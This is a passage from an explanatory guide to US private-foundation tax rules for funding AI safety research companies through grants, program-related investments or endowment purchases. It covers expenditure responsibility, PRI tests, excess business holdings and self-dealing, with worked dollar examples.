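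Older guides may give figures half as high. Congress doubled the initial rates and the managers' caps in 2006, according to the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Taxes on taxable expenditures*. The copy of the Treasury's tax regulation published by Missouri Southern State University still has the old initial rates of 10% and 2.5% and caps of $5,000 and $10,000, but the statute overrides the regulation.

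The managers are the directors, trustees, officers and employees with authority over the grant. The caps apply to all of them together, and the IRS can collect the full amount from any one of them who is liable. A manager owes the initial tax only for agreeing to a payment they knew was a taxable expenditure, and the additional tax only for refusing to correct it.

Ignorance of the law is not always a defense. Freeman Law's *Private foundations taxable expenditures and excise taxes IRS issues guidance* describes *Thorne v. Commissioner* (1992), in which the Tax Court focused on whether a manager knew the relevant facts about the grants, not whether he knew that they were taxable. A manager who gives a lawyer all the facts and relies on a reasoned written opinion is ordinarily safe from personal tax even if the opinion turns out to be wrong, but the foundation would still owe its 20% tax.

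A foundation that has owed one of these excise taxes before, or whose violation is willful and flagrant, can also owe a penalty equal to the tax unless it had reasonable cause. That would raise the $400,000 to $800,000. The IRS can also terminate a foundation's status for willful repeated violations, and two can be enough.

### How mistakes happen and come to light

According to Moss Adams' *3 Steps of Grantmaking Due Diligence for Private Foundations* (2021), foundations are often surprised to learn that they have made taxable expenditures, for example by giving to a charity that had already lost its exemption. If a nonprofit AI lab has a for-profit subsidiary with almost the same name, a foundation could easily make a similar mistake by sending the grant to the subsidiary's bank account.

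*Expenditure Responsibility and Equivalency Determination* (2019), by the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, reports that foundations often wrongly list grant recipients, sometimes including for-profit companies, as public charities on their tax returns and disclose nothing about expenditure responsibility. This error suggests that the foundation didn't notice that the expenditure responsibility rules applied, so it may also have skipped the required pre-grant inquiry and written agreement.

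A new accountant may find the problem while preparing the next return, or an IRS auditor may find it. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* instructs auditors to review all of a foundation's spending, pick out the grants to organizations that are not public charities, and check each one against every requirement. Form 990-PF is also open to public inspection, and the foundation generally has to send a copy to its state attorney general.

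A grant with inadequate paperwork may be a taxable expenditure even if the foundation meant well and supervised it carefully. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner* (1989), a foundation had given money to two other foundations. According to Adler & Colvin, it had supervised the recipients adequately but had not properly documented its supervision. The Tax Court held that the grants were taxable expenditures, partly because the documents lacked the commitments that the regulation requires. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS reached the same result for a foundation that left a grant off its original return and added it only in an amended return after the deadline.

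Another easy mistake is to mix the grant with the company's general funds, especially if the finance team automatically moves spare cash into one interest-bearing account. Invoices and time sheets may show that the company spent the right amount on the study, but they might not be enough to keep the grant compliant, because the separate-fund rule requires the money to be kept apart continuously. The foundation should ask for a statement from the project account soon after the first payment rather than wait for the annual report.

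### What the foundation can correct

The foundation can avoid the 100% tax by correcting the problem in time. The deadline is normally when the IRS formally notifies the foundation that it owes the 20% tax or when it assesses that tax, whichever comes first. If the foundation misses this deadline but corrects the problem within a further correction period, the IRS will cancel the 100% tax. To have the 20% tax removed too, the foundation must correct the problem and show, under section 4962 of the tax code, that it had reasonable cause for the mistake and did not willfully neglect the rules.

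Reporting failures are the easiest to fix. If the only problem is a missing report, the foundation can correct it by getting the report from the company or filing the missing information with the IRS. If the company never produces its report, the foundation can still correct the failure by making all reasonable efforts to get it and telling the IRS, as long as an investigation finds that the company did not misuse the money.

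For other violations, the foundation has to recover as much of the money as possible. If it can't recover everything, the IRS may impose further conditions, such as a ban on new grants to the company, better procedures, or quarterly reports on all of the foundation's spending.

A missing inquiry or agreement is therefore much more serious than a missing report. The foundation can't correct either omission just by writing the document afterward. It would ordinarily have to ask for the $2 million back, even if the company had spent it as intended, and without a signed agreement it might have no contractual right to repayment.

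## Making a program-related investment

Instead of making a grant, the foundation could put the $2 million into the company as a program-related investment (PRI), by buying shares or making a loan. The foundation might later recover the money and spend it on other charitable work.

Congress created program-related investments (PRIs) as an exception to the rule against investments that jeopardize a foundation's charitable purposes. The IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, a guide for the agency's examiners, puts the initial tax for breaking that rule at 10% of the investment, or $200,000 on a $2 million investment. A PRI does not trigger that tax, however risky it is, but the other foundation rules still apply, such as the ban on self-dealing.

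### The three-part test

The Treasury regulation, *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments*, sets three conditions:

- The primary purpose of the investment is charitable, scientific, educational or another purpose that foundation grants may serve.
- Producing income or a gain in value is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or taking part in an election campaign is not a purpose at all.

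Section 4944(c) of the tax code sets the conditions on charity and profit, and the Treasury added a third on politics. The foundation may hope to make money, as long as this is not a significant reason for the investment. Even a minor political purpose disqualifies the investment.

The charitable purpose counts as primary only if the investment significantly furthers the foundation's charitable work and the foundation would not make it without that connection. If the foundation's investment committee would have bought the shares anyway for its technology portfolio, the purchase fails the test, however good the research is. The IRS guide tells examiners to read board minutes, contracts and due diligence files, so the board should record its reasons before it signs.

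An investment doesn't qualify as a PRI just because the foundation spends the profits on charity. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation buys $100,000 of a corporation's common stock and later uses the dividends for its charitable programs. The purchase is not a PRI, because the investment itself does nothing for those programs. For the same reason, a foundation can't call its shares in a fast-growing AI developer a PRI by promising to spend the gains on safety grants.

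The regulation's political condition allows a company to talk to legislators about bills of direct interest to it if the cost would be a deductible business expense. Federal law now denies that deduction for most lobbying, so the exception offers less protection than it did when the Treasury wrote it in 1972. The foundation should make sure that none of its $2 million pays for lobbying, and it should not describe the investment in its files as a way to influence AI legislation.

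### Would a profit-seeking investor accept the terms?

The regulation sets no maximum return. One relevant factor is whether people investing solely for profit would be likely to accept the same terms as the foundation. If they would, that suggests the foundation wanted the profit too, but it does not settle the matter. Under the regulation, a large gain alone is not conclusive evidence of a profit motive.

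When the Treasury added new examples to the regulation, one commenter asked it to say that a PRI could earn more than the prime rate, a benchmark for bank loans to strong borrowers (Federal Register, 2016). The Treasury thought this unnecessary because its examples generally compare a PRI's return with the market rate for a similar risk and don't suggest an absolute limit. An 8% loan can therefore be below-market if ordinary lenders would charge the same borrower 15%.

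The expected return therefore matters more than the best possible one. Suppose the foundation pays $2 million for its 5% stake in the example company, and later funding rounds dilute that stake to 3%. The table uses invented odds to compare a round that few investors want with one that many want.

| Result after seven years | Foundation receives | Odds in the unpopular round | Odds in the popular round |
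|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | Nothing | 70% | 40% |
| The foundation gets its money back | $2 million | 20% | 30% |
| A buyer pays $600 million for the company | $18 million | 10% | 30% |
| **Average result** | | **$2.2 million** | **$6 million** |

Either investment could return nine times the original sum. But the average return is about 1.4% a year in the unpopular round, which a venture investor would refuse, and about 17% a year in the popular round, which many would accept.

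A foundation can calculate almost any expected return by changing the probabilities it assumes. Refusals from venture firms that saw the same terms are much better evidence that profit-seeking investors would not make the investment.

### How the drug example fits a safety company

The regulation's ten original examples mostly involve poor people and run-down urban areas. In April 2016, the Treasury added nine more, which also cover scientific research, the environment and the arts. None of the examples involves AI or software. The one closest to an AI safety company involves a business that develops drugs.

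In that example, the business has shown that it could develop a vaccine within ten years for a disease that mainly affects poor people in developing countries. Neither it nor its competitors will do the work, because the likely return is too low. To change that, a foundation buys common stock in a subsidiary that the business sets up to develop the vaccine. The Treasury's conclusion is that the purchase is a PRI. Most of the facts have a counterpart at a safety company:

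| Vaccine developer | Safety company |
|---|---|
| Its research shows that the vaccine is feasible | Early experiments suggest that a method for detecting deception in AI models could work |
| No commercial business will pay for the work | Customers won't pay for the research, and venture firms have declined to fund it |
| The foundation buys shares in a subsidiary devoted to the vaccine | The foundation buys shares in a research subsidiary, or restricts its money to research |
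| Poor people get the vaccine at an affordable price, and others may pay the market price | Nonprofits and academics get the tools cheaply, and businesses pay the full price |
| The subsidiary promptly publishes substantially all the useful results, while protecting its patents | The company makes the same promise |
| The expected return is below the market rate for a similar risk | The foundation's forecast shows the same, and investors' refusals support it |

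The comparison is weakest on who benefits. Poor people at risk of a disease are an obvious group for a charity to help, while the first users of a safety tool may be wealthy AI developers. But in the example, the foundation's stated purpose is to fund scientific research in the public interest, not to relieve poverty. The Treasury also told a commenter that research to cure a disease can be charitable even if the disease doesn't mainly affect developing countries. A safety company that publishes its research can rely on the same scientific purpose.

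Another commenter asked the Treasury to remove the promise to publish, arguing that affordable vaccines were charitable enough. The Treasury kept it because the example followed the facts of an earlier IRS ruling, but it said that investments without all of the same elements might also qualify. A safety company that needs to withhold a dangerous finding is therefore not automatically excluded, although the example supports its case less as it withholds more.

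The subsidiary also keeps the vaccine work separate from the rest of the business. The example company does its research and sells its software through one corporation. It could create a research subsidiary, but its venture investors might object to putting valuable discoveries in a company with different shareholders. For a $2 million investment, a contract restricting how the example company uses the money is simpler.

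If a safety company is an LLC taxed as a partnership, buying part of it raises further problems that buying shares in a corporation doesn't. The law attributes the LLC's activities to the foundation, so the foundation would have to consider the effect on its own exemption and whether it was running an unrelated business. Because of this attribution, the Treasury declined to include an example of such an investment.

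### Buying on the same terms as other investors

A foundation can make a PRI on the same terms as other investors. In another of the 2016 examples, a new business will collect recyclable waste in a developing country. A few commercial investors who care about the environment have bought shares, but the business can't raise enough from others because the expected return is too low. A foundation then buys common stock on the same terms as the first investors. The purchase is a PRI even though the shares could earn a high return if the business succeeds.

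The comparison is with investors who want only profit, which excludes the early backers of the recycling business because they also cared about waste. Similarly, if two wealthy AI researchers have bought shares in the example company because they worry about AI risk, their investment doesn't show that the deal is commercially attractive. The foundation should ask the company for a list of the investors it approached, the terms it offered them and their replies.

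The recycling business differs from the safety company because its only activity, collecting waste, directly reduces pollution, so the foundation can support the entire business. In that example, the Treasury accepts fighting environmental deterioration as a charitable purpose, but none of its examples does the same for reducing risks from AI. A foundation could argue that monitoring software protects the public from AI failures in the same way, but restricting its money to published research is safer than asking the IRS to accept software sales as charitable.

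In a variation on the recycling example, the business offers the foundation shares as an inducement to make a low-interest loan, after commercial investors have rejected the same terms. The loan and the shares together are a PRI. This example gives some support to a foundation that wants to lend money to an AI safety company and also share in any success.

### Structuring the $2 million

The foundation could buy preferred shares. Venture investors usually choose these because preferred shareholders are paid before common shareholders if the company closes or is sold.

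A foundation could also use a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares when the company next raises money. Investors often want a discount on those shares for lending early. With a 20% discount, a $2 million note would convert into shares worth $2.5 million at the new round's price. If the foundation gave up the discount and charged only 2% interest, it could point to a specific financial sacrifice. It would not have that evidence if it bought preferred shares at the same price as other investors.

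The Michael & Susan Dell Foundation has used convertible notes, among other tools, for PRIs, according to its *Investments FAQ*. Brown (2026) warns in *Demystifying Program-Related Investing* that convertible notes add work because a foundation's staff must understand share valuations and exits as well as lending.

Neither structure obliges the company to do anything charitable. For that, the foundation needs a side letter, a contract between the company and one investor. It might include these terms:

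| Subject | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Use of the money | To spend the $2 million only on interpretability research and on publishing it, and none of it on lobbying or elections |
| Publication | To release methods, results and code within 90 days of finishing a study, except for details that would be dangerous to share |
| Access | To charge nonprofits and university researchers $10,000 a year for monitoring software that normally costs $50,000 |
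| Reporting | To send yearly accounts, a progress report and a signed statement that it has kept its promises |
| Change of mission | To warn the foundation before it ends the research or stops publishing, and to buy back the shares or help sell them if it does |
| Sale of the company | To make any buyer keep the publication and access promises for five years |

Some of these terms are compulsory because a PRI in a company requires expenditure responsibility. Under *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations*, the company must sign much the same commitment as it would for a grant, but its yearly financial reports must be of the kind commercial investors would ordinarily require, along with a statement that it has complied with the terms.

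The extra restrictions on grants to non-charities, including the separate fund, don't apply to PRIs. Brown still lists separate accounting among the burdens of expenditure responsibility, and the company will need some way to show where the money went. The yearly reports continue for as long as the foundation holds the investment, so shares held for seven years would require at least seven reports, compared with two for the 18-month grant.

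### Leaving if the mission changes

The foundation should decide at the start when it will sell its shares. In an earlier draft of the example with the loan and shares, the foundation planned to sell once the business became profitable or it was clear that it never would. The Treasury removed that sentence after a commenter asked whether a foundation was obliged to sell. A foundation is not obliged to, but the Treasury said that an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose can be an important sign that the purpose is genuine.

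A PRI keeps its status if the foundation changes the terms mainly for charitable reasons, and ordinarily also if the change prudently protects the foundation's money. For example, if the company ran short of cash, the foundation could give it another year to repay the note.

Under the regulation, an investment can stop being a PRI after a critical change in circumstances, such as when it comes to serve an illegal purpose or the private purposes of the foundation or its managers. It is less clear whether a lawful change of strategy, such as ending the research to concentrate on software, would count as a critical change. If an investment does stop being a PRI because of such a change, the tax on jeopardizing investments can't apply until the 30th day after the foundation or one of its managers learns of the change.

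Thirty days is very little time to sell shares in a private company. A promise by the company to buy them back may not help much, because a struggling startup might have no cash, and company law may forbid it to pay one shareholder at the expense of its creditors. The foundation would have more leverage if it paid $1 million at closing and $1 million after the first publication. But one foundation employee told Brown that staged payments had made a deal more complicated than necessary.

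### Payout and tax

When the foundation pays the company the $2 million, that amount counts toward its payout, which leaves $18 million of this year's $20 million to distribute. Brown also notes that the payout calculation excludes outstanding PRIs. While the PRI is outstanding, the foundation calculates 5% of $398 million instead of $400 million, so it has to distribute $100,000 less each year.

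What happens later depends on how much of the money comes back:

| Outcome | Effect on required spending | Tax at 1.39% |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails | None: the original $2 million still counts | None |
| The company repays the note after four years, with $160,000 of interest | $2 million more in the year of repayment | $2,224 |
| The foundation sells its shares for $18 million | $2 million more in the year of the sale, while the $16 million gain goes to the endowment | $222,400 |

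The first $2 million is added back to the foundation's required spending because the foundation already counted it toward that requirement. Brown, by contrast, treats interest as income that stays in the endowment, and the last row shows a gain on shares treated the same way. After tax, that gain would raise the foundation's required payout by about $790,000 a year.

The last row also assumes the ordinary tax on investment income applies to a gain on PRI shares. The Gates Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 describe that tax as covering interest, dividends and net realized gains on investments. The foundation should still check the tax treatment with its accountant before selling the shares.

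Advocates of PRIs often emphasize that the same money can do charitable work more than once. Brown models three foundations that each start with $100 million. One puts 10% of its yearly payout into five-year loans at 2% interest, and another puts in 20%. After 20 years, both have distributed significantly more than the third, which makes only grants. But Brown assumes that borrowers fail to repay just 5% of the principal. Shares in an AI startup are far riskier than these loans, so the example foundation should be willing to invest even if it expects to lose the money.

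### When other investors want the shares

The same safety company can be an easy case or a hard one, depending on who else wants to invest. Suppose 30 venture firms have refused because they doubt that anyone will pay for interpretability research, and two individuals concerned about AI risk have committed $1 million. The foundation's $2 million would let the research go ahead, and the refusals would be good evidence that the deal would not attract an investor who wants only profit. This case resembles the recycling example.

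Now suppose that investors have offered $30 million for the $10 million round. If the foundation invests $2 million, a venture firm can invest $2 million less. The company still raises $10 million and will probably do the same research. The foundation would struggle to explain how its purchase significantly furthered the science, and the demand from other investors would make it look as if the foundation had bought the shares for profit.

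A side letter would partly solve the problem, because the foundation could point to promises that a venture firm would not have requested. But every shareholder bears part of the cost of free tools and cheap access, so the other investors would be accepting those promises too when they bought their shares. If they still wanted to invest at the same price, the terms would still attract people seeking profit. The foundation's case would be stronger if it also gave up something of its own, such as the discount on a convertible note. It should give up no more than it needs to, because any excess would enrich the other owners.

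One of the original 1972 examples is more useful for a popular company. A foundation makes a low-interest loan to a financially secure business listed on a national stock exchange so that the business will build a plant in a deteriorated urban area, which it would otherwise consider too risky. The loan is a PRI despite the size and wealth of the business, because it pays for something charitable that the business would not have done without it.

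A foundation could copy this approach with an oversubscribed safety company. It might lend $2 million at 1% interest for a public study of deception across many developers' models, which the company would not otherwise do. The company's popularity with investors would matter much less, since no profit-seeking lender would offer that loan. The foundation would give up most of the financial gain, but it could show clearly what its money had paid for.

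A foundation might also want shares in a leading company to influence its decisions about safety. That motive could be sincerely charitable, but none of the regulation's 19 examples relies on a minority shareholder's influence alone, and a 5% stake would rarely be enough to change a company's strategy.

Investments in the most attractive companies are therefore the hardest to justify if the foundation buys the same shares as everyone else. These companies can also refuse a foundation's conditions more easily because they have other sources of money. This seems a reasonable result of a rule meant to send charitable money where private investors won't go, but a foundation may end up owning shares mostly in companies with weak businesses, even if a stronger company would do better research.

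Investing early can reduce this problem. Under the IRS guide, examiners should judge an investment by the facts at the time the foundation made it, not by how it turned out. If venture firms rejected the company in 2027 but competed for its shares in 2029, a stake the foundation bought in 2027 could remain a PRI. Buying more shares in 2029 would be a new investment, and the foundation would probably need new reasons for it.

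### The Gates Foundation's investments

The Gates Foundation, which works on global health, poverty and US education, set the best-known precedent for PRIs in research companies. It made its first PRI in 2009 and by 2016 had made nearly 50, worth more than $1 billion, according to SOCAP Global. Devex's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Strategic Investment Fund* profile says the program began as a $400 million pilot and grew to $2.5 billion.

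The Gates Foundation has used program-related investments to change what companies work on. *Investing for Impact with Program-Related Investments* (Brest, 2016) describes share purchases meant to induce biotech startups to work on neglected diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis. The foundation's *Investment Approach* says it seeks "Global Access commitments" from its partners. These commitments serve a similar purpose to the example company's side letter. The foundation buys shares in companies at stages ranging from their first large venture round to after they have gone public.

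The Gates Foundation's most famous success with program-related investments is Anacor, a biotech company. The foundation bought a $5 million stake in 2013, according to BioSpace's *Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation Gets $86.7 Million Windfall*. Three years later it sold nearly all of its shares for $86.7 million, about 17 times what it had paid. ImpactAlpha reports that the foundation also gave Anacor $18.3 million in contracts for research on neglected diseases, so most of its money paid for specific research. A safety funder could similarly combine a small share purchase with a larger project grant.

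The windfall depended partly on luck. According to Financial Advisor's *Gates Gets Surprise 87 Million from Neglected Disease Stake*, the result could have been very different if regulators had not approved Anacor's drug Kerydin. The article also reports that ordinary investors dislike such deals because it is hard to tell their own shareholders that they are funding technology they may have to give away.

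The foundation has also invested in companies that other investors wanted to fund. It agreed to buy $55 million of shares in the German company BioNTech as part of a collaboration on HIV and tuberculosis, and further grants could bring the total to $100 million, according to MedNous' *Gates Foundation invests in BioNTech*. The foundation bought the shares before BioNTech's work on COVID-19, as ImpactAlpha's *Catalytic Capital* notes, and later stood to make a large gain. The foundation says in its *FAQ* that it generally wants other investors to at least match its money, and that some of them invest for financial returns.

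This practice suggests that commercial interest in a company is compatible with a PRI if the foundation gets a charitable commitment in return. But it shows only what one foundation and its lawyers were willing to do, not how the IRS would rule on those deals. The Gates Foundation also has an easier argument than a safety funder, because its target diseases mainly affect poor people and the regulation includes an example about such diseases.

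Not all of the foundation's investments have done well. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Eyes Wide Open* reports that in 2011 the foundation lent $10 million to a biotech startup that it knew would probably fail financially. At the end of 2025, it still held equity PRIs with a gross value of $762 million, which it had written down by $279 million, or 37%. It also realized equity losses of $67 million in 2024 and $9 million in 2025. These figures understate its long-run results, since successful investments such as Anacor leave the accounts once the foundation sells them. But they are still a better guide to the risks of startup shares than the 5% loss rate in Brown's model of loans.

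The value of the Gates Foundation's PRI assets also fell, from about $1.09 billion at the end of 2020 (*Consolidated Financial Statements*, 2021) to $572 million at the end of 2025. The foundation still made 11 new PRIs in 2025, down from 16 in 2024.

A smaller funder may find the Gates Foundation's model hard to copy, because Gates typically invests $5 million or more at a time and employs specialists from investment banking, venture capital and private equity. The example foundation would probably have to hire an adviser or follow a more experienced investor.

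### How many foundations make PRIs, and what they cost

PRIs are rare. Brown examined tax returns for 2023 and found 421 foundations that appeared to have made genuine PRIs, about 0.4% of all US private foundations. Together they invested $1.35 billion. Many others had wrongly reported ordinary grants or investments as PRIs.

In *A grant isn't always the right tool*, Anderson and Brown (2026) attribute the low numbers partly to a belief that PRIs need special legal expertise and extensive paperwork. They consider that belief largely wrong. Brown interviewed staff at 36 foundations that had recently started making PRIs, and they were about evenly split on whether the process was difficult. One foundation had replaced a 50-page loan agreement with a three-page version. Another was still negotiating 70-page agreements full of protections it never intended to enforce.

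Investing in a startup is harder than these findings may suggest. Half of the foundations in Brown's sample had each put no more than about $1.5 million into all their PRIs combined, less than the example foundation wants to put into one company. Brown advises newcomers to start with simple loans to established nonprofits, where the charitable purpose is usually easier to show.

No law requires a legal opinion before a PRI, but some foundations want a lawyer's letter confirming that the investment qualifies. Brown reports that these letters can be expensive and slow to obtain. The cost matters most for small deals, since $40,000 in legal fees would be 2% of a $2 million investment but 20% of a $200,000 one. One foundation in the study asks the company's lawyers to explain in writing why the work is charitable, then writes its own memo on whether it agrees. The company therefore bears some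 of the expense, and the foundation doesn't rely entirely on the company's view.

A foundation can also ask the IRS for a private letter ruling, though it doesn't need one. When the Treasury was preparing the 2016 examples, several commenters complained about the cost and delay of these rulings. One proposed faster treatment for deals due to close in four to six months, which is a long time for a startup raising money. The Treasury said such changes were outside the scope of the regulation. It also declined to let one foundation rely on another's ruling, so each foundation investing in the same safety company would need its own to be certain.

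The other work is easier to share. One foundation told Brown that it follows larger funders into deals and has its lawyers review the documents those funders have already negotiated. Doing the same could make a first investment in a safety company affordable for the example foundation, although its board would still have to record its own charitable reasons and collect the company's reports every year.

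## Investing from the endowment and handling insiders' shares

A grant or a PRI takes money from a foundation's charitable budget. The example foundation could instead buy the company's shares with its endowment, the money it invests to pay for future grants. The company could then spend the $2 million on salespeople, servers or rent, because an ordinary investment does not have to be charitable. The foundation must show that the purchase is a sensible investment. It must also make sure that it and its insiders together don't own too much of the company, and that no insider profits improperly from the deal.

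### What counts as a prudent investment

Section 4944 of the tax code taxes investments that jeopardize a foundation's charitable purposes. Under the Treasury regulation, an investment jeopardizes those purposes if the managers failed to use "ordinary business care and prudence" in providing for the foundation's short-term and long-term financial needs. They can consider the expected return, including growth in value, the risk of price changes and the need to diversify. They judge each investment separately, taking the whole portfolio into account.

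The regulation doesn't ban any type of investment, but it calls for close scrutiny of some, including short selling, options, warrants and shares bought with borrowed money. Venture capital is not on that list, but a foundation that lends to a startup and receives warrants (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) should expect closer scrutiny.

Two of the regulation's examples resemble a startup investment. In the first, a foundation with $100,000 in assets puts $8,000 into a young company that has a new product, an established competitor and little prospect of paying dividends soon. Most advisers rate the shares as high-risk, and the purchase may be a jeopardizing investment. In the second, the facts are the same except that the company's managers have successfully started businesses before and customers have placed substantial orders, and the purchase is not a jeopardizing investment.

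The example foundation would be risking 0.5% of its assets, compared with 8% in the regulation's example. If its endowment earns $24 million a year, losing the whole $2 million would cost it one month's income. It should still investigate the company as a careful investor would, for example by reading its customer contracts, checking the founders' records and comparing the price with similar deals. A purchase that was prudent when it was made does not become a jeopardizing investment because the company later fails.

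If the purchase was imprudent, the foundation owes the $200,000 initial tax for each year or part of a year until either it sells the shares and reinvests the proceeds safely or the IRS formally acts. If the foundation does not fix the problem in time, it owes a further tax of 25%, or $500,000. Managers who knowingly approved the purchase can also owe 10%, up to $10,000 in total.

### Accepting a lower return for the mission

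Foundations used to worry that they would owe this tax if they accepted a lower return for the sake of their mission. IRS Notice 2015-62, described earlier, removed much of that worry. Under the notice, managers also don't have to choose the most liquid investments, which matters for startup shares that a foundation may be unable to sell for ten years.

The notice brought federal tax policy closer to state law. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, which requires charities to consider an asset's special value to their purposes, along with risk, return and diversification. A mission-related investment must therefore satisfy both federal and state standards.

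Neither standard specifies how much return a foundation may give up. The popular hypothetical funding round discussed earlier, with an average return of about 17% a year, is hard to defend as a PRI but easy to defend as an endowment investment. The reverse is true of the unpopular round, which averages about 1.4%. The board could cite the notice to justify funding that round from the endowment, but a PRI would be safer.

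A round with an expected return of 7% might be too profitable to qualify comfortably as a program-related investment (PRI) and too risky for the investment committee to approve as an endowment investment. The board should choose one route before it pays, and its minutes should reflect that choice. Praising the likely profits would undermine the case for a PRI, but if the board invests from the endowment, minutes that dismiss profit would be poor evidence of prudence.

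### Why the purchase does not count toward the payout

A foundation meets the payout rule by spending on charity. Buying shares as an ordinary investment only changes what the endowment holds, so the example foundation would still have to distribute the full $20 million this year.

The shares also stay in the asset base used to calculate future payouts. If the $2 million stake grew to $100 million, the foundation would have to distribute about $5 million a year because of those shares alone. If it could not yet sell any of them, it would have to find the cash elsewhere in its portfolio.

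| | Grant | PRI | Endowment investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the foundation must show | The company will use all the money for charity | The main purpose is charitable, and profit is not a significant one | The investment is prudent |
| What the company can fund | The agreed research | The agreed charitable purpose | Any part of its business |
| Expenditure responsibility | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect on this year's $20 million payout | Covers $2 million | Covers $2 million | None |
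| Rule against jeopardizing investments | Does not apply | Exempt | Applies |
| Ceiling on business holdings | Does not apply | Exempt | Applies |
| Ban on self-dealing | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| If the company succeeds | No financial return | The original $2 million goes back into required spending, and the gain to the endowment | All proceeds go to the endowment |

An endowment investment is therefore the simplest route in principle and often the most useful to the company, but it does not replace charitable giving.

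### The ceiling on ownership

Congress wanted to stop donors from using foundations to control family businesses while taking tax deductions. Section 4943 therefore limits a foundation to 20% of a company's voting stock, minus whatever its insiders ("disqualified persons") hold.

Suppose the foundation and its founding donor's family supply the example company's entire $10 million round. The foundation pays $6 million for 15% of the company, and the family pays $4 million for 10%. The family's 10% counts toward the 20% limit, so the foundation can hold only 10%. The foundation's other 5%, worth $2 million, is an excess business holding. The first tax is 10% of that value, or $200,000, and the foundation can owe it again each year. If the foundation never sells the excess, it can owe an additional tax of 200% of its value, or $4 million.

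The foundation has three main ways to avoid this result:

- **Outside control.** The combined ceiling rises to 35% if the foundation can show that people who are not its insiders effectively control the company. If the company's own founders hold most of the votes and are unconnected to the foundation, the combined 25% is lawful.
- **A very small stake.** A foundation has no excess holdings in a company if it and any related foundations own no more than 2% of the votes and 2% of the total value. In the example company, that is $800,000 of shares. This is a threshold, not an allowance, so a foundation with 5% can't ignore the first 2%.
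- **A PRI.** Shares that qualify as a PRI don't count as business holdings. If the 15% stake met the PRI test, the foundation would owe no tax under section 4943.

A convertible note does not count as stock until it converts. The foundation can hold nonvoting shares above the ceiling if its insiders together own no more than 20% of the voting stock. Both options suit a foundation that wants to finance a company without having much say in it.

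Insiders' shares include those they hold through funds and those held by their family. A donor who owns a tenth of a venture fund is treated as owning a tenth of the fund's shares in the company. A donor's spouse, parents, children and grandchildren count as family, but brothers and sisters do not. The foundation should ask its directors and main donors for a list of their holdings before it invests, and update the list every year.

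### Time to sell

A foundation that exceeds the limit by buying shares itself gets no grace period. If an insider's purchase puts the foundation over the limit, it has 90 days to sell, starting when it learns or should have learned of the purchase. That is a short time to sell shares in a private company with few potential buyers.

A foundation gets much more time to dispose of donated and inherited shares. Suppose a donor gives the foundation 30% of the example company, worth $12 million, and no other insider owns any. If the 20% ceiling applies, the foundation has five years to dispose of the 10% above it, worth $4 million. The IRS can allow another five years for an unusually large gift or bequest of complex or diverse holdings if the foundation has tried diligently to sell and submits a plan.

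The foundation may not need to sell if the company keeps raising money. In the earlier case, where the foundation and family held 25%, a new round that sold 20% of the company to outsiders would reduce their combined stake to 20%. But the tax for a year depends on the largest excess during that year, so later dilution does not erase a tax the foundation already owes.

Finding a buyer can be harder because self-dealing rules bar the foundation from selling the shares back to the donor, even above market value.

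### Buying from an insider

Section 4941 prohibits most financial dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls "disqualified persons". They cannot sell or lease property to each other or, with limited exceptions, lend to each other. An insider cannot use the foundation's assets for their own benefit. The foundation can pay an insider reasonable fees for necessary professional services, but that exception does not allow the insider to sell it shares.

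Suppose one of the foundation's directors bought shares in the example company years ago and now wants to sell them. It would be self-dealing for the foundation to buy them for $500,000, even if an independent appraiser valued them at exactly that amount and the other directors voted on the purchase without the seller in the room. It would still be self-dealing if the director offered a 20% discount.

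The selling director owes the initial tax, not the foundation. The tax is 10% of the amount involved, or $50,000, for each year or part of a year until the seller corrects the transaction or the IRS formally acts. Another director who knowingly approved the deal can owe 5%, which would be $25,000, but the initial tax on managers is capped at $20,000 in total. If the seller doesn't correct the transaction in time, the seller owes an additional tax of 200%, or $1 million.

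To correct the sale, the parties must undo it without leaving the foundation worse off, so the director bears any loss and the foundation keeps any gain. If the shares have risen to $900,000, the director must pay $900,000 to take them back. If they have become worthless, the director must still return the $500,000 the foundation paid.

These rules are stricter than those for a defective grant, because the IRS cannot cancel the initial tax on self-dealing even when there was reasonable cause. The example foundation should buy new shares from the company, or existing shares from an employee or investor unconnected to the foundation.

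### When the donor already owns part of the company

Buying new shares from the company solves the problem only if the company is not a disqualified person, meaning that the foundation's insiders together hold no more than 35% of the company's votes. The foundation's own shares do not count toward this 35%.

The table shows what would happen if the example foundation used endowment money to buy its 5% stake, depending on how much of the company its donor held. All percentages are after the round, and every share has one vote.

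| Donor's stake | If no outsider controls the company | If outsiders control the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Allowed | Allowed |
| 18% | 3% is excess ($1.2 million), with a first tax of $120,000 | Allowed |
| 25% | All 5% is excess ($2 million), with a first tax of $200,000 | Allowed |
| 33% | All 5% is excess, with a first tax of $200,000 | 3% is excess, with a first tax of $120,000 |
| 40% | Self-dealing | Self-dealing |

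A PRI would remove the excess holdings in the middle rows, but neither a PRI nor a grant would make the last row lawful. At a 40% stake, the foundation could not pay for the company's published interpretability study, however valuable the research was.

The order of payments can matter if the donor's stake is close to the threshold. Suppose the donor holds 44% before the round and will hold 33% once all $10 million arrives. If the foundation pays first, it is buying from a company that is still a disqualified person. If the other investors pay their $8 million first, the donor's stake drops to 34.7%, just below the threshold. The foundation should not sign a binding agreement before then, and it would need a lawyer's advice even if the payments are made in that order.

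A donor with a smaller stake can still benefit improperly. Suppose the donor owns 10% of the company and the foundation pays $2 million for shares worth $1 million. The existing owners gain from the $1 million overpayment, and the donor's share of that gain is about $100,000. The foundation would be using charitable assets to benefit an insider, even though the company is not a disqualified person.

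The regulation does allow incidental or tenuous benefits. If the foundation paid the same price as unrelated investors, an improvement in the company's reputation would probably qualify. The investment would be harder to defend if the company were about to run out of cash and only the foundation invested, because the donor's shares might otherwise be worthless. An independent lead investor who set the price and put in more money than the foundation would be good evidence that the foundation was not bailing out its donor.

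### The rule for public charities

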